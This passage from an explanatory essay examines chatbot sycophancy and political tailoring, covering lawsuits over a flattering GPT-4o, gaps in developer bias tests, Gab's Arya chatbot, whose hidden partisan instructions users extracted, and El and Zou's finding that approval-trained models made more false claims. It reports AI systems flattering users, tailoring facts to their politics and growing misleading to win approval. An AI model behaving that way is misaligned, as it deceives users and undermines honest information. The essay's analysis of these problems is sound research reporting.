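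People may also dislike having their confidence shaken. Their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6 percent with the default. A drop in confidence can mean that someone has learned something, but users who rate the chatbot just afterwards may mark it down for this. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. The accurate version led them to add the most text, but the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Users might therefore not notice any benefit from the accurate version on simple tasks.

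### Customers who need the truth

Businesses that won't pay for inaccurate work, such as law firms, are a growing part of the market. OpenAI said its revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

This pressure may not protect everyone else, because a company can sell the same model in different versions. Naveed and Fain's four versions all scored between 53 and 54 percent on ordinary knowledge questions when no user was pushing for an answer. They differed greatly only when a user insisted on something false. A developer could give businesses the accurate version and consumers the agreeable one without training a second model.

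Lawsuits put pressure on the consumer version too. In November 2025, families and users filed seven suits in California accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Several involved suicides, and others delusions. Chatbot conversations are private, but users keep a record, so a person who has been harmed can show a court exactly what the chatbot wrote.

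Someone who got a one-sided answer about burglary has no comparable injury to sue over. Lawsuits can therefore deter companies from the worst forms of sycophancy without reducing mild, widespread catering. The risk to a company's reputation has a similar effect. Users mocked the GPT-4o update because its flattery was absurd, but few people post screenshots of an answer that seems sensible and leaves out one number.

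### Written rules and political tests

Developers also publish their own rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Fortune quotes OpenAI's rule on sycophancy: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". The rule was already in place when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests for opposing positions and checks whether they handle both equally well. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

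A model could do well on paired requests and still cater to users. Suppose one person asks for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and another asks for one against. A model that writes both equally well should pass, because each person asked for a one-sided essay. But the test wouldn't detect whether the model also sides with users who simply ask whether gun laws work. Timoneda points out that both companies' tests vary the slant of the prompt rather than the identity of the user, and stop after a single exchange, so they would miss the kind of tailoring he found in his own scripted conversations.

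Every way of handling a political question also has drawbacks for the developer. Answering everyone the same way annoys those who disagree, adapting to each user invites accusations of pandering, and refusing makes the product less useful. In Timoneda's account, these drawbacks vary by topic, which would explain why systems that adapted to users on abortion did not do so on Nazism. This also means a company's policy could change with the political climate, even if its model's knowledge does not.

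### A chatbot for each side

Some companies have built chatbots for people with particular politics. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, launched several in early 2024. Users soon got its main chatbot, Arya, to reveal that Gab had instructed it to believe that the Holocaust was exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. Everyone who used Arya got the same slant, as readers of a partisan newspaper do. Gab's owner has similar politics to many of its users, so the instructions could reflect his own beliefs as well as theirs.

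Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, added an AI search tool in August 2025, using technology from Perplexity. When Axios tried it, the tool drew mostly on conservative outlets, above all Fox News, while Perplexity's own public search chatbot used a wider range of sources for the same questions. Yet the Truth Social tool also gave the Washington Post answers that contradicted Trump about the 2020 election and tariffs. Narrowing a chatbot's sources can tilt its answers, but it doesn't remove what the underlying model learned from other sources. An owner who wants reliably partisan answers has to give the model explicit instructions, as Gab did, or retrain it.

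These products have far fewer users than the general chatbots, and the general ones may make them unnecessary. In August 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT should take a middle position by default but that users should be able to push it far from there. CJR quotes him as saying, "If you’re like, ‘I want you to be conservative,’ it should reflect you." One company could then serve people who would once have bought rival newspapers.

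Choosing a conservative setting is more like subscribing to a partisan paper than like having a chatbot infer your politics from its memory, because the user knows she chose it. But the setting can stay on for years, and when she later asks about crime figures, she may have forgotten it or may have wanted it to affect only the tone. A company could offer the setting and still limit catering by letting it change which arguments and values an answer emphasises, but not which facts it includes.

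### Training models to win an audience

Like chatbot companies, a shop, a campaign or an influencer could train a model on approval. They could take an open model, show its messages to an audience, and train it to write more like the ones the audience preferred. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

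For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. The model trained on the message that most of them preferred, and in one version it also learned to predict their thoughts. Afterwards it competed against the untrained version on new examples, and GPT-4o checked the messages for claims that the source material didn't support.

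The results for the version that learned from the audience's thoughts were:

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
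| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. In the elections task, populist language also became more common. One candidate's description changed from a "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it.

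The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, refers to a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts on the same task became more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. Training on approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but gains in approval and losses in truthfulness don't always occur together, and most of the changes were small.

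The main reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini, playing a shopper, may respond to things that real shoppers ignore. El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on real people, not the campaign messages or posts. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent.

Simulated shoppers also never receive the watch case, so they can't discover that it isn't silicone and leave a bad review. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation, that kind of feedback keeps news outlets honest. The experiment is therefore most relevant to claims that audiences rarely get to check, which include many political ones. It also doesn't test tailoring to individuals, because the model learned what pleased most of a mixed audience rather than each person in it.

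### Many versions of one story

To tailor its coverage, a publisher in the invented city could also give a language model the crime figures and all its subscriber data, and ask for a separate article for each group of readers. The software could show several headlines to a few hundred people in each group, keep the ones that got the most clicks or renewals, and write new versions of those. Editors already test headlines this way, but paying reporters to write 50 versions of every article would cost too much, while a model can write them for almost nothing.

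In Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula, a reader's preferred slant closes a fixed share of the gap between the data and her belief. Suppose the figure in the data is 2, the gloomy resident believes it is 10, her neighbour believes it is −2, and both dislike slant three times as much as contradiction. A newspaper with one edition has to compromise between them, but one that writes for each reader can print 4 for her and 1 for him, the figures they like best. Even a publisher with no competitors would then have a reason to give people with different beliefs different news.

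A campaign can use the same method, but it wants everyone to reach the same conclusion, so it changes only the argument to suit the reader, not the conclusion as the publisher does. To win support for a new police station, it might tell parents about school safety and shopkeepers about theft.

Small political groups may gain most from AI. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that some of AI's largest political effects will come from making it cheaper for groups with few resources to produce messages and monitor people. A local party branch could soon afford messaging and monitoring that once required a national campaign's budget.

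### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Tailoring arguments to the individual helps less than people often assume. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with 19 language models that tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. When a model had information about the person, such as their party and their reasons for their current view, persuasion rose by less than one percentage point on average.

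Other changes mattered much more. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This result, from a very large sample of real people, supports the pattern in El and Zou's simulations.

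Earlier studies found mixed but mostly modest benefits from tailoring. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts published an experiment with 8,587 people in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to each person's characteristics. The tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than messages GPT-4 wrote without that information. Ben Tappin and colleagues reported in 2023 that choosing the most suitable of several existing messages for each type of person could beat other strategies by 70 percent or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and choosing messages by more than one characteristic added nothing.

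The strongest contrary result comes from a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters only when it had a few personal details about its opponent. The experiment was much smaller than the *Science* study, so it is weaker evidence that tailoring generally has a large effect.

The gains are probably small partly because a good argument tends to shift the views of different kinds of people by similar amounts. If evidence that a new police station would cut theft persuades both parents and shopkeepers, the campaign gains little by working out which group each person belongs to.

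These studies don't show that catering is harmless, because they measured how far messages moved people towards a position chosen in advance. A publisher that caters might lower the ratings of readers who give a policy 2 out of 10 and raise the ratings of those who give it 8. The average might not change, as in Batista and Griffiths' model, so a persuasion study could find no effect.

Reinforcement can also affect people without changing their ratings on such a scale. Someone who already rates a policy at 10 can't go higher, but she can become more certain, give money, turn out to vote, or ignore a later article that should have changed her mind. To measure this, researchers would have to give people agreeable articles for months and then see how they respond to good evidence against their view. A publisher can profit without any of these changes, as long as the reader renews her subscription.

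*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* likewise predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of news use and behaviour. This prediction is reassuring about mass manipulation but less so about catering, which means giving people more of what they already choose.

### What governments require

No US federal law requires chatbots to be politically balanced or forbids them to flatter, and constitutional free speech protections would make a general rule against slant hard to defend in court. The government has more freedom over what it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Guidance in December 2025 directed agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and, by March 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Altman promised that GPT-6 would comply, according to Asianet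 Newsable.

The order targets supply-side slant, which developers build in, but exempts political judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. It therefore does almost nothing about demand-side slant. A model like the one Altman described, which takes a middle position by default and turns conservative or progressive on request, could comply. The order also doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, although a developer may prefer to build one model for everybody.

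American states have paid more attention to sycophancy. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned the main AI companies in a letter that sycophantic and delusional answers might break existing state laws, and asked for independent audits. The letter created no new rule. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might not realise it. The law doesn't limit how much a chatbot may agree with its users.

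The European Union has broader rules, but none of them bans catering itself. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary flattery would rarely meet that standard. Since October 2025 a separate regulation has required labels on political advertisements and forbidden advertisers to target them online by profiling people's political opinions, religion or other sensitive characteristics. This limits campaigns that send each voter a different paid message, but not publishers that rewrite their own articles or chatbots that answer questions.

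The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, may affect chatbots more. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which puts it under the law's strictest rules. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that ChatGPT is the first chatbot classified this way and that OpenAI has four months to comply, which gives it until the end of December. OpenAI will have to identify and reduce risks, including those to elections and to users' mental well-being. A regulator could reasonably ask whether ChatGPT gives different voters different facts about the same election.

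The law also requires yearly independent audits and lets approved researchers request data from the largest services. If that data includes anonymized samples of real answers, researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers to people with different politics without having to simulate the users. It is not yet clear how much OpenAI will have to share, and the obligations don't cover chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated.
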